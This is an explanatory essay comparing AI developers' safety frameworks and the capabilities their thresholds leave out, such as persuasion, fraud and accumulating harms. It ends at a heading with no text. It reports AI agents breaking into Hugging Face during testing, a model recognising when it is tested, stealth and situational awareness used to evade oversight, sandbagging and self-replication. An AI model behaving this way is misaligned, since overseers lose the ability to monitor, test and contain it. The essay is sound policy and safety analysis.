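# Dangerous AI capabilities that safety frameworks do not list

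## What safety frameworks list, and what they leave out

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe dangers it tests its models for and what safeguards each danger requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed such documents under the name "responsible scaling policies", and the developer Anthropic released its first version in September 2023. OpenAI, Google and others have since published theirs. Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

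Each framework covers a handful of threat domains, which are kinds of danger that the developer names and tests for. Biological weapons and cyberattack are typical. But a model may have other abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Some of these are on no developer's list, and others are on one developer's list but not another's. An unlisted capability is an ability of this sort for which the framework under discussion sets no threshold.

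### From threat model to safeguard

Work on a domain starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI contributes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a fairly concrete one for biology and chemistry. In it, a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background in the field, wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon and gets help from the model that the tools available in 2021 could not have provided. The harm counts only if it is severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

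The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical capability creates a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it could complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention if connected to laboratory equipment.

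Google reasons in much the same way. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of abilities a model would need for each. That set is called a Critical Capability Level, or CCL. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, added a lower level, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that would be significant but not severe.

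OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The company runs automated tests first, having set in advance the score that would suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. It can then follow them with slower work, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help out of the model) or laboratory studies. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around refusals. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to go off early, because a model might cross a capability level between two rounds of testing.

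People then decide how to respond. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI must not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the associated risk. At the Critical level, the requirement for safeguards starts during development, whether or not the company plans a release. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring how customers use it, limiting access to trusted users, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

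OpenAI went through this sequence in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. In early August it judged that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company isolated its research systems more strictly, monitored every use of Astra with tools, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks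 on its latest models intended for deployment. It took these measures partly because of the threshold and partly because of an incident in July, when its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and promised a revision.

Some frameworks add a last element, the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. Google requires one before the external deployment of a model that has reached a CCL. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a "Safeguards Report" instead. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published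 that November, lists them among the processes the company has introduced.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar form. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. One is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The section depends heavily on that claim, because an argument of this kind covers only the dangers that somebody thought to model.

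### The lists in late 2026

OpenAI has a second list, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can sign the code to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. The new framework sets a far lower bar for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says "remains the foundation" for its handling of the most serious risks.

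The EU Code lists four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must always assess. Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8. It relies heavily on periodic risk reports, and the August 2026 report records updated thresholds for two domains. Other developers, including Meta, also have frameworks.

| List | Domains with a threshold | Named, but under study or without a threshold |
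|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging (underperforming in tests); autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber offence; biological and chemical; loss of control (partly exploratory) | Harmful manipulation; nuclear and radiological |
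| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory); machine learning R&D and misalignment | No separate category |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Include automation of AI R&D and novel biological and chemical weapons | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic assesses by structured argument |
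| EU Code of Practice | Signatories define their own | Always to be assessed: CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

Every row includes biological and chemical weapons and, in some form, AI that speeds up its own development or escapes human control. The frameworks agree less about other capabilities. Google's CBRN level includes nuclear weapons, while both of OpenAI's documents keep nuclear and radiological threats under study. OpenAI explains that the decisive knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to get, so nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. The two companies may still agree about how bad a nuclear attack would be. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and gives them priority in its research.

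### A threshold, a study programme, or nothing

A safety framework may set a threshold for a capability, list it as under study, or leave it out.

When a framework sets a threshold for a capability, the developer has to test for it and hold back any model that has it but lacks the safeguards. The commitments are looser for a capability under study. OpenAI undertakes to develop the threat model, work on better measurements and share summaries of its findings where feasible. One capability under study, with no threshold, is long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI still cites it as the reason for requiring a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving once a model reaches High or Critical in any listed domain. If a framework omits a capability altogether,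 it imposes no duty specific to that capability.

Safety frameworks treat persuasion in three different ways. Persuasion is any communication that changes what people believe or do, and manipulation does this by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. OpenAI's two frameworks differ. Its Frontier Governance Framework names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples, but sets no tiers for it and describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it did not meet the five tests for listing.

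The gap between the two companies is narrower than the table suggests. Google calls its manipulation level exploratory, warns that it may change substantially, and recommends only moderate security, because the harm would develop slowly and society could build defences. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often deal with manipulation better than testing before release. In practice, though, a Google model that reached the manipulation level would need an assessment of the remaining risk, with a safety case, before a public release. Neither OpenAI document describes a level of manipulative ability at which a release has to wait.

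### Safeguards outside the frameworks

A developer may still address a danger that its framework leaves out. OpenAI states that its other safety measures cover many harms below the framework's bar, and persuasion is the clearest case. The company prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates misuse, including influence operations, and sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a body that works on ways to record where content came from. It also publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised these rules in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and conceded that its current models do not fully reflect the update.

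Anthropic's usage policy serves a similar purpose. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that the version in effect from November 12, 2026, prohibits deceptive campaigns of any kind, political or commercial. This includes using fake accounts and building tools for influence operations. Anthropic also clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in finance.

A usage policy binds the customer, and the developer enforces it when it notices a breach. A behaviour rule works only as far as training has instilled it. A threshold, by contrast, applies before anyone has misused the model. The developer assesses what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its refusals, and the release depends on the result. A usage policy may well be enough for an influence campaign that investigators can spot and shut down. It offers weaker protection when the harm is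 hard to see or is done before investigators can act.

A danger's absence from a list does not usually mean that the company overlooked it. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published in Future of Being Human, Andrew Maynard finds the developers "surprisingly diligent" in mapping risks and examines how they choose which to prioritise.

### The candidates

Six candidates for listing are either partly covered by some lists or missing from most. Persuasion matters because one system could influence the beliefs of many people at once, through conversations tailored to each. Long-horizon planning is an enabling capability, which does no particular harm itself but makes many harms easier. Google accordingly treats agency and reasoning as cross-cutting abilities rather than as a domain. Fraud by AI agents means deceiving people out of money with little or no human supervision.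 OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers theft and extortion under loss of control, if the model acts autonomously, but has no category for a person who uses a model to defraud others. Market manipulation, in which trading agents distort prices or learn to collude, has no domain of its own at OpenAI or Google. AI could also help a small group seize control of a state or another institution by doing work that would otherwise require many willing people. The existing lists address this mainly through election interference and cyberattack. Accumulating harms are slight for each user but large across millions of users, so there is no single incident to which OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion could apply.

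## The tests a danger must pass to be listed

OpenAI publishes the conditions under which a danger gets a threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The company calls a domain with thresholds a Tracked Category. According to OpenAI, a capability belongs there if it creates a risk that meets five tests:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, enables a severe harm.
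- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome as described, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
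- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

A danger must pass all five tests. If it fails one, OpenAI may still make it a Research Category, either because nobody can yet measure it rigorously or because it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other dangers. The tests date from April 2025 and may change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

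OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as an influence. That framework, published two months before OpenAI's version, set four criteria: a risk had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable (Meta, 2025). A plausible risk needed a causal pathway and at least one threat scenario that Meta could simulate. Meta defined catastrophic as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but gave no figure. OpenAI quantified severity and made measurability a separate test.

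The wider industry uses similar criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, gives four features of a risk that suits a safety framework in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): the AI adds to the risk that existing tools pose, the harm is severe and large in scale, there is a credible pathway to the harm, and the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible.

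### Google's way of choosing

Google derives its Critical Capability Levels by working backwards from a severe harm to the minimal set of capabilities that each foreseeable path to it requires, and publishes no checklist of this kind. Suppose that one path to a blackout requires a model to find a flaw in grid software, stay hidden, and act on several substations at once. Those three capabilities are the minimal set, because a model with only two of them cannot complete that path.

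Google uses internal lists of risks, its own experts and outside research to choose the domains where early research suggests that significant or severe risks are most likely to arise. It does not require that the harm be sudden or that good tests already exist. Google considers what other public models can do only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, whereas OpenAI applies its net-new test when deciding whether to list a domain.

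Google can therefore set a threshold for manipulation while calling it exploratory. It can also list machine learning research as a "cross-cutting risk factor", meaning that it makes several kinds of harm more likely without being a harm itself. But outsiders have little basis for challenging an omission by Google. A critic of OpenAI can dispute whichever of the five tests an omitted danger supposedly fails, while a critic of Google has to argue about what is foreseeable.

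### Plausible

The plausibility test excludes speculative harms, but a harm does not have to be likely to pass. The Frontier Model Forum holds that a risk can be credible even if it will probably never happen. It also warns developers, who have little history to go on, against becoming too speculative.

Biological weapons pass easily because OpenAI can name the person (a novice), the product (a known biological threat) and the stages between the idea and the release. AI self-improvement passes less easily. OpenAI describes the danger as a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose severe consequences are hard to predict. The early steps are fairly clear, but OpenAI doesn't say how people would get hurt. It tracks self-improvement anyway, yet it leaves autonomous replication, in which a model survives and copies itself without human help, as a Research Category because it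 says the threat models are "not yet sufficiently mature". The threat models for the two seem to differ only in how mature they are.

Meta met the same difficulty when it added loss of control to its list. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the 2025 document, focuses on two failures that many of the possible catastrophes would require, rather than trying to list the catastrophes. People could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in operation. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" after such a failure.

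This is a sensible way to handle a missing last step, but it works only when the routes to harm share a bottleneck. Some dangers may have dozens of individually unlikely routes and no shared bottleneck. The plausibility test would tend to exclude such dangers because nobody could describe any one route convincingly, even if the routes together made harm quite likely.

### Severe

To pass the severity test, a danger must be capable of causing the worst outcomes. Biology also passes this test, since OpenAI estimates that spreading the ability to create a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could cause millions of deaths. Chemical weapons are a weaker case. OpenAI rates their potential severity lower, and it uses biological evaluations to decide when a model has reached a threshold for the combined biological and chemical category.

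Cyberattack is hard to fit to the test for another reason. At the High level, OpenAI describes the harm as a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, and no single attack has to be severe. This can still count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, which sets no time limit and does not require the harm to come from one event.

OpenAI's threshold is high compared with others. Britain's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum reports, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The Forum itself defines large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars. A $50 billion loss would meet the Forum's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

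The kinds of harm a test counts may matter more than the amount it requires. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. FEMA, the American emergency agency, also counts extraordinary disruption to "government functions" in its definition of a catastrophic incident. A danger that ended a country's elections but left people alive and the economy intact would probably fail OpenAI's test.

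### Measurable

A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Cybersecurity meets the measurability test best, because a tester can have a model attack a well-defended system and see whether it succeeds. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations.

Biological capabilities are harder to test, because evaluators cannot let a novice make a weapon. OpenAI instead tests whether a model can provide useful knowledge and help with troubleshooting. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's threshold is unclear about whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a known threat.

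AI self-improvement fits the tests worst. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI's leading indicator for Critical is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. Its lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that by the time anyone could confirm the lagging indicator, the company would have gone through at least three more generations.

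Google avoids part of this problem in its thresholds on machine learning research, where it may use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work, alongside formal tests. Google reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a fair guide. The same reasoning does not apply to weapons or cyberattacks, because an attacker may try much harder than the developer did.

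Measurability differs from the other four tests because it depends on the available evaluations as well as on the danger. Two dangers could be equally likely and equally deadly, but only the one with good evaluations would get a threshold. A danger could also become eligible because someone published a better evaluation, even if the danger itself had not changed.

The effect of OpenAI's test depends on how strictly the company reads it. The framework requires only that OpenAI *can* construct or adopt suitable evaluations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied it, sets a much stricter standard by describing Tracked Categories as "established areas where we have mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". If developers build evaluations mainly for the dangers they already track, an untracked danger could never get the mature evaluations it needs to be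 listed.

OpenAI commits to improving the science of measurement for each of its Research Categories, which could help dangers that are hard to measure now qualify for its main list later. It makes no such commitment for persuasion, which is on neither list, though it says it continues to study its models' persuasive abilities.

Other developers do not formally require a danger to be measurable, but difficulties with measurement still affect their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum includes advanced autonomous behaviour among the domains its members are converging on, while acknowledging that there is no established way to assess it. In 2025, Meta conceded that evaluation science could not yet definitively measure how much a model helps an attacker, and it left the judgement to experts and senior managers. Its newer framework sets aside some potentially catastrophic outcomes until further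 research allows Meta to measure them rigorously.

Dropping the measurability test would also create a problem, because a company can always deny that its model has reached a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. It is probably better to list a danger if it passes the other tests, and to say openly that, for now, people will judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

### Net new

The net-new test limits the list to what AI adds. A state laboratory could already make a biological weapon in 2021, so making one is not in itself new, but a novice making one would be. Much depends on OpenAI's qualification about scale, actor and cost, because nearly any old harm becomes new for some actor at some cost. The qualification is especially important for cyberattacks, since criminals were breaking into companies long before language models existed. OpenAI's concern at the High level is that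 AI will remove the bottlenecks that have limited the number of attacks.

The fixed date keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose that each year's model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by two percentage points. Each release looks nearly harmless compared with the previous one, but by the fifth, the chance is ten points higher than in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also gives the counterargument that a fixed baseline can handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

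OpenAI tries to accommodate both concerns. It uses a fixed baseline to choose its domains, but it may relax the safeguards in a domain if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

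Meta's original wording compared the outcome with what "existing tools and resources" could achieve. It gave no date, so a harm that an earlier chatbot had made possible might not have counted as new. Meta has since added the words "but without access to general-purpose AI".

Self-improvement is again a difficult case, because OpenAI measures it against 2024. Mowshowitz questions that choice. He thought that against a 2021 baseline, models were already very close to the High threshold when the framework came out. OpenAI could answer that it wants to detect a change from its recent pace of research. But a 2024 baseline treats the help its researchers already had from AI that year as normal, and a fixed baseline is supposed to prevent that.

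The test also fails to consider how likely an outcome was, only whether it was possible. Suppose a state weapons programme had a 30% chance of success in 2021, and a model raises that chance to 60%. The danger has doubled, but under a literal reading of the test the outcome is not net new, because the same state could have achieved it at the same scale and cost without the model.

### Instantaneous or irremediable

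Stopping a release in advance makes most sense when people could not correct the harm afterwards. If a harm builds up visibly and people can reverse it, the developer can watch for it and withdraw the model. The Frontier Model Forum justifies its own version of the test by saying that the risks in question usually come without enough warning for anyone to respond.

A cyberattack on a power grid passes the test because people feel the harm at once. An engineered pandemic takes longer to spread, but it passes because, as OpenAI notes, society has few safeguards against it. It is less clear whether self-improvement passes, because OpenAI calls the risk only "potentially irremediable", while the test requires the harm to be inevitable.

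Because of the word "or" in Meta's criterion, a harm fails the test only if it is both slow and remediable. A fast harm that people can repair would pass, and so would a chemical that seeped into a country's groundwater for twenty years if nobody had a way to remove it. Meta gives a looser account when it explains that some catastrophic harms fall outside its framework because they "unfold gradually" or are partly remediable. Under the criterion as worded, a harm is not disqualified just for being gradual.

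The meaning of "irremediable" is less obvious, but the sensible reading is that people can no longer prevent the worst of the harm once the process has begun. If permanent damage were enough, every lethal danger would pass, because death cannot be undone, and the test would exclude very little. Whether people can prevent the worst depends on whether they notice in time, whether a remedy exists, and whether they will use it.

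Mowshowitz criticizes the last of these tests. He accepts part of its reasoning, that a harm society can deal with after it starts is a good candidate for leaving out. But some harms damage the ability to respond. People whom an AI has persuaded of something may see nothing to correct, and so never use a remedy that exists in theory. The same problem arises with any danger that disables the people or institutions who would have to act against it. A developer that assumes they will respond normally will classify such a danger as remediable and leave it off the list.

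### One capability, two verdicts

Whether a danger passes the tests can depend heavily on how it is described, as an invented example shows. A model can forge complete safety records for buildings, including photographs, sensor readings and engineers' notes, and experts cannot tell them from real ones. Dishonest contractors use it to skip inspections, and over ten years unsafe apartment blocks spread across a country.

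This danger is plausible because a dishonest contractor has a reason to take each step. It is measurable because a developer could give experienced inspectors a mix of real and forged records and count their mistakes. It is severe if the contractors put up enough blocks, and net new if a small contractor can now do cheaply what once required a corrupt inspector at every site. But it fails the remaining test because the danger grows slowly, and once the authorities find out, they can reinspect the buildings and repair them. OpenAI would therefore have no reason to set a threshold.

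The danger passes all five tests if the threat model includes one more sentence: an earthquake strikes, the blocks collapse within a minute, and thousands of people die. The model, the contractors and the buildings are the same as before, but the outcome is now the collapse, and people feel the harm immediately.

Other small changes would reverse the verdict again. The outcome may not be net new if the user is a large construction firm that already employs skilled forgers. If the harm is a loss of public trust in inspections, a forgery test no longer tracks it closely, and it becomes doubtful whether the harm can be measured.

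OpenAI gives no rule for deciding where an outcome begins. One reasonable rule would be to ask whether anyone would discover the forgeries before the earthquake. If random site visits would catch most of them, a remedy is available and the danger can stay off the list, however severe the outcome described. But that depends on how inspectors work, so no evaluation of the model can settle it.

### The argument over strict tests

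Developers defend strict tests mainly by arguing that their attention and resources are limited. Meta argues its method lets it concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of "spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size.

The safeguards are also burdensome. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a model that reaches a Critical threshold can halt development. A company is unlikely to accept such burdens for every imaginable harm, and if it promised to, it would soon look for reasons to break the promise. A short list of defined thresholds also lets outsiders check a model's published results against what the developer said it would do.

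The Frontier Model Forum also argues that governments in different countries generally acknowledge the dangers that safety frameworks address, whereas views of other AI risks vary more with culture. Developers can therefore agree on common rules more easily for pandemic risks than for issues such as political speech.

Mowshowitz thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He believes a plan to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, especially for systems that can act on their own. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Similarly, people might have good reason to fear a very capable system before they can describe what it would do. Mowshowitz would therefore track autonomous replication at the top level even if no one has tied it to a particular harm. He also regrets that OpenAI dropped "unknown unknowns",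 a category in its earlier framework. OpenAI can still add a danger once it becomes known, but he considers that a completely different policy because by then it may be too late.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues instead that that category never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it. This seems right, if incomplete, because nobody can write a threshold for a danger that nobody has described, and an empty category gives a developer nothing to test.

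A better reply to Mowshowitz is that some safeguards work without a description of the attack. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing layers of protection that ranged from sandboxes (sealed environments for research) to monitoring models in use. If a sandbox keeps a model off the internet, it blocks unforeseen attacks as well as expected ones. A developer could then keep its list short and rely on general protections for unlisted dangers.

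The reply is good but incomplete. Containment can fail, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and it doesn't stop customers from misusing a released model through ordinary-looking requests. The general protections also depend partly on the list. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misbehaviour only once a model reaches a threshold in a tracked domain, so a model that was dangerous only in an unlisted way might never trigger that requirement.

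OpenAI has since moved some way towards Mowshowitz's position. On November 30, 2026, it proposed that leading developers adopt thresholds for general intelligence and prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). At the initial threshold, a developer would first have to show that it could monitor its systems' behaviour well enough. Such a rule could apply without anyone identifying a pathway to a particular harm or using a 2021 baseline.

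The proposal still needs a measurement. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ for models, and would combine it with other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but how closely it tracks the potential for severe harm is much less certain, so the proposal would face the same difficulty as the measurability test.

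## Whether "no threshold reached" means acceptable risk

A company that finds a model below every threshold still has to decide whether to release it. If Google's assessment indicates that a model has reached neither a Critical nor a Tracked Capability Level, the company deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. It reasons that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to significant or severe harm.

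Google may mean only that the risk is acceptable within its four domains, which are CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research with misalignment. It says elsewhere in the framework that its other practices deal with other risks. But a company releases a whole model, including whatever the model can do outside those domains. As grounds for a release, the rule needs three premises:

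- Completeness: the listed domains cover the main paths from the model to severe harm.
- Height: each threshold sits low enough that a model below it adds little to the danger.
- Detection: the company's tests would reveal it if the model had crossed a threshold.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows. The completeness of the list also matters for a model that has reached a threshold. When a model reaches the cyber level, Google accepts the remaining risk once the safeguards against cyber misuse and the security for the weights are adequate. Neither condition concerns dangers outside the listed domains.

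### Thresholds and tests

Google's reason covers significant harm as well as severe harm, but only two domains have a Tracked Capability Level, the lower threshold intended for significant harm. One is CBRN weapons. The other is stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and understand the setting in which it runs. In cyber and manipulation, a model just short of the critical level could still do significant harm without reaching any of Google's thresholds. Google says it may add more Tracked Capability Levels as its threat modelling develops.

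The evidence on detection is mixed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because it did poorly on tests of stealth. The reviewers considered the results moderately good evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use.

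In October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching the critical levels for cyber and biological risk and the tracked level for stealth when run without safeguards. It added safeguards in response. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which quotes this finding, also points out that the model is much more likely than its predecessors to recognise when it is being tested. Mowshowitz thinks it is unclear how much this affects the results. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a low score is less reassuring.

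### How a list can be incomplete

The simplest failure is a missing domain. Google published its first framework in May 2024 but set no threshold for manipulation until September 2025, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced one. For those sixteen months, a model could have been dangerously manipulative without reaching any threshold. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts four editions of the framework in 23 months. These frequent revisions are to Google's credit, but they also suggest that nobody should treat any one edition as complete.

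Barrett and colleagues reviewed version 3.0 of Google's framework and concluded that its categories "do not cover the complete risk universe". They found that it covers neither risks from mistakes nor risks from many AI agents interacting, although Google DeepMind's own researchers have described both elsewhere. Version 3.1 mentions such structural risks only where a model's ability to do AI research might make them worse.

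Mistakes are a particular problem for Google's method, which starts from the minimal set of capabilities that a path to severe harm requires. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers looked for disasters that had required neither. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, nobody was hiding anything, but the faulty code ran on an important system and the ordinary controls failed.

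These examples involve conventional software, and neither caused losses near OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as a mark of severe harm. Still, both examples show that the minimal set can be much smaller than a developer assumes. An AI agent with permission to update widely used software could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's through a simple error, and testing its most impressive abilities would not reveal that risk.

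A list can also fail because several abilities can be dangerous together even when each is below its threshold. Suppose a criminal uses a model to try to shut down a hospital's computers. The model's hacking gets the criminal into the network 5% of the time and, once inside, shuts the computers down 40% of the time, so the attack works in 2% of attempts. A second model can talk a help-desk worker into revealing a password half the time, but it cannot hack, so it cannot shut the computers down once it gets in. A model with both abilities gets in slightly more than half the time and succeeds in about 21% of attempts, roughly ten times as often as the first.

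Google's definitions could cover this case, because its cyber level depends on how much harm the model helps to cause, however the attacker gets in. The weakness is more likely to be in the testing. A company that measured hacking in technical exercises and manipulation in separate conversations could find neither score concerning. The criminal could also use one company's model for the hacking and another's for the phone call, and each company tests only its own model.

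Other combinations fall between the domains. Barrett and colleagues give the example of misuse combined with misalignment. A user might ask for a limited attack, and a model with aims of its own might carry it much further. The reviewers also describe "precursor pathways", in which a model in use today weakens a company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The earlier model might do this deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. Tests of the earlier model could find no ability to cause severe harm, because it only made the later harm possible.

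Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on what it can do. When a model has reached a threshold, Google considers the scope of its deployment in assessing the remaining risk. Below the thresholds, the number of users does not affect the result under Google's rule. Car-safety engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how well those people could control the situation. The reviewers applied this scheme to Gemini 2.5 Pro and judged that exposure could be high if Google used the model across products such as Search, Android and Chrome.

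### How much risk could remain

The risk that remains after safeguards depends heavily on how much of it falls in the domains a framework lists. Suppose that the listed domains carry 60% of the severe risk from a model, and that safeguards remove 90% of the risk in those domains. Safeguards would then leave 46% of the original risk, made up of 6% from the listed domains and all of the 40% from unlisted dangers. In general, if *s* is the share of risk in listed domains and *e* is the fraction of that share that safeguards remove, the remaining fraction of the original risk is 1 − *s* × *e*.

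| Share of severe risk in listed domains | Remaining if safeguards remove 90% of that share | Remaining if safeguards remove 99% of that share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 40.6% |
| 80% | 28% | 20.8% |
| 95% | 14.5% | about 6% |

If the listed dangers account for 60% of the risk, even perfect safeguards against them would leave the other 40%. Making the safeguards 99% effective instead of 90% would lower the remaining risk by about five percentage points, while keeping them at 90% and extending the list to cover 80% of the risk would lower it by eighteen. If the list already covers 95% of the risk, the same improvement in safeguards would lower the remaining risk by more than eight points, while listing every other danger would lower it by less than five.

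Nobody knows how much of the severe risk the listed capabilities cover. A developer who believes the figure is 95% cannot demonstrate it, and neither can a critic who believes it is 60%. The frameworks offer little help here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that they typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

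The calculation concerns a model that needs safeguards in the listed domains. If a model is below every threshold, and the thresholds and tests are good, those domains contribute little severe risk, so most of any severe risk the model poses must come from unlisted dangers. That risk may be tiny, but the company cannot infer this from the tests it ran.

### The defence of a short list

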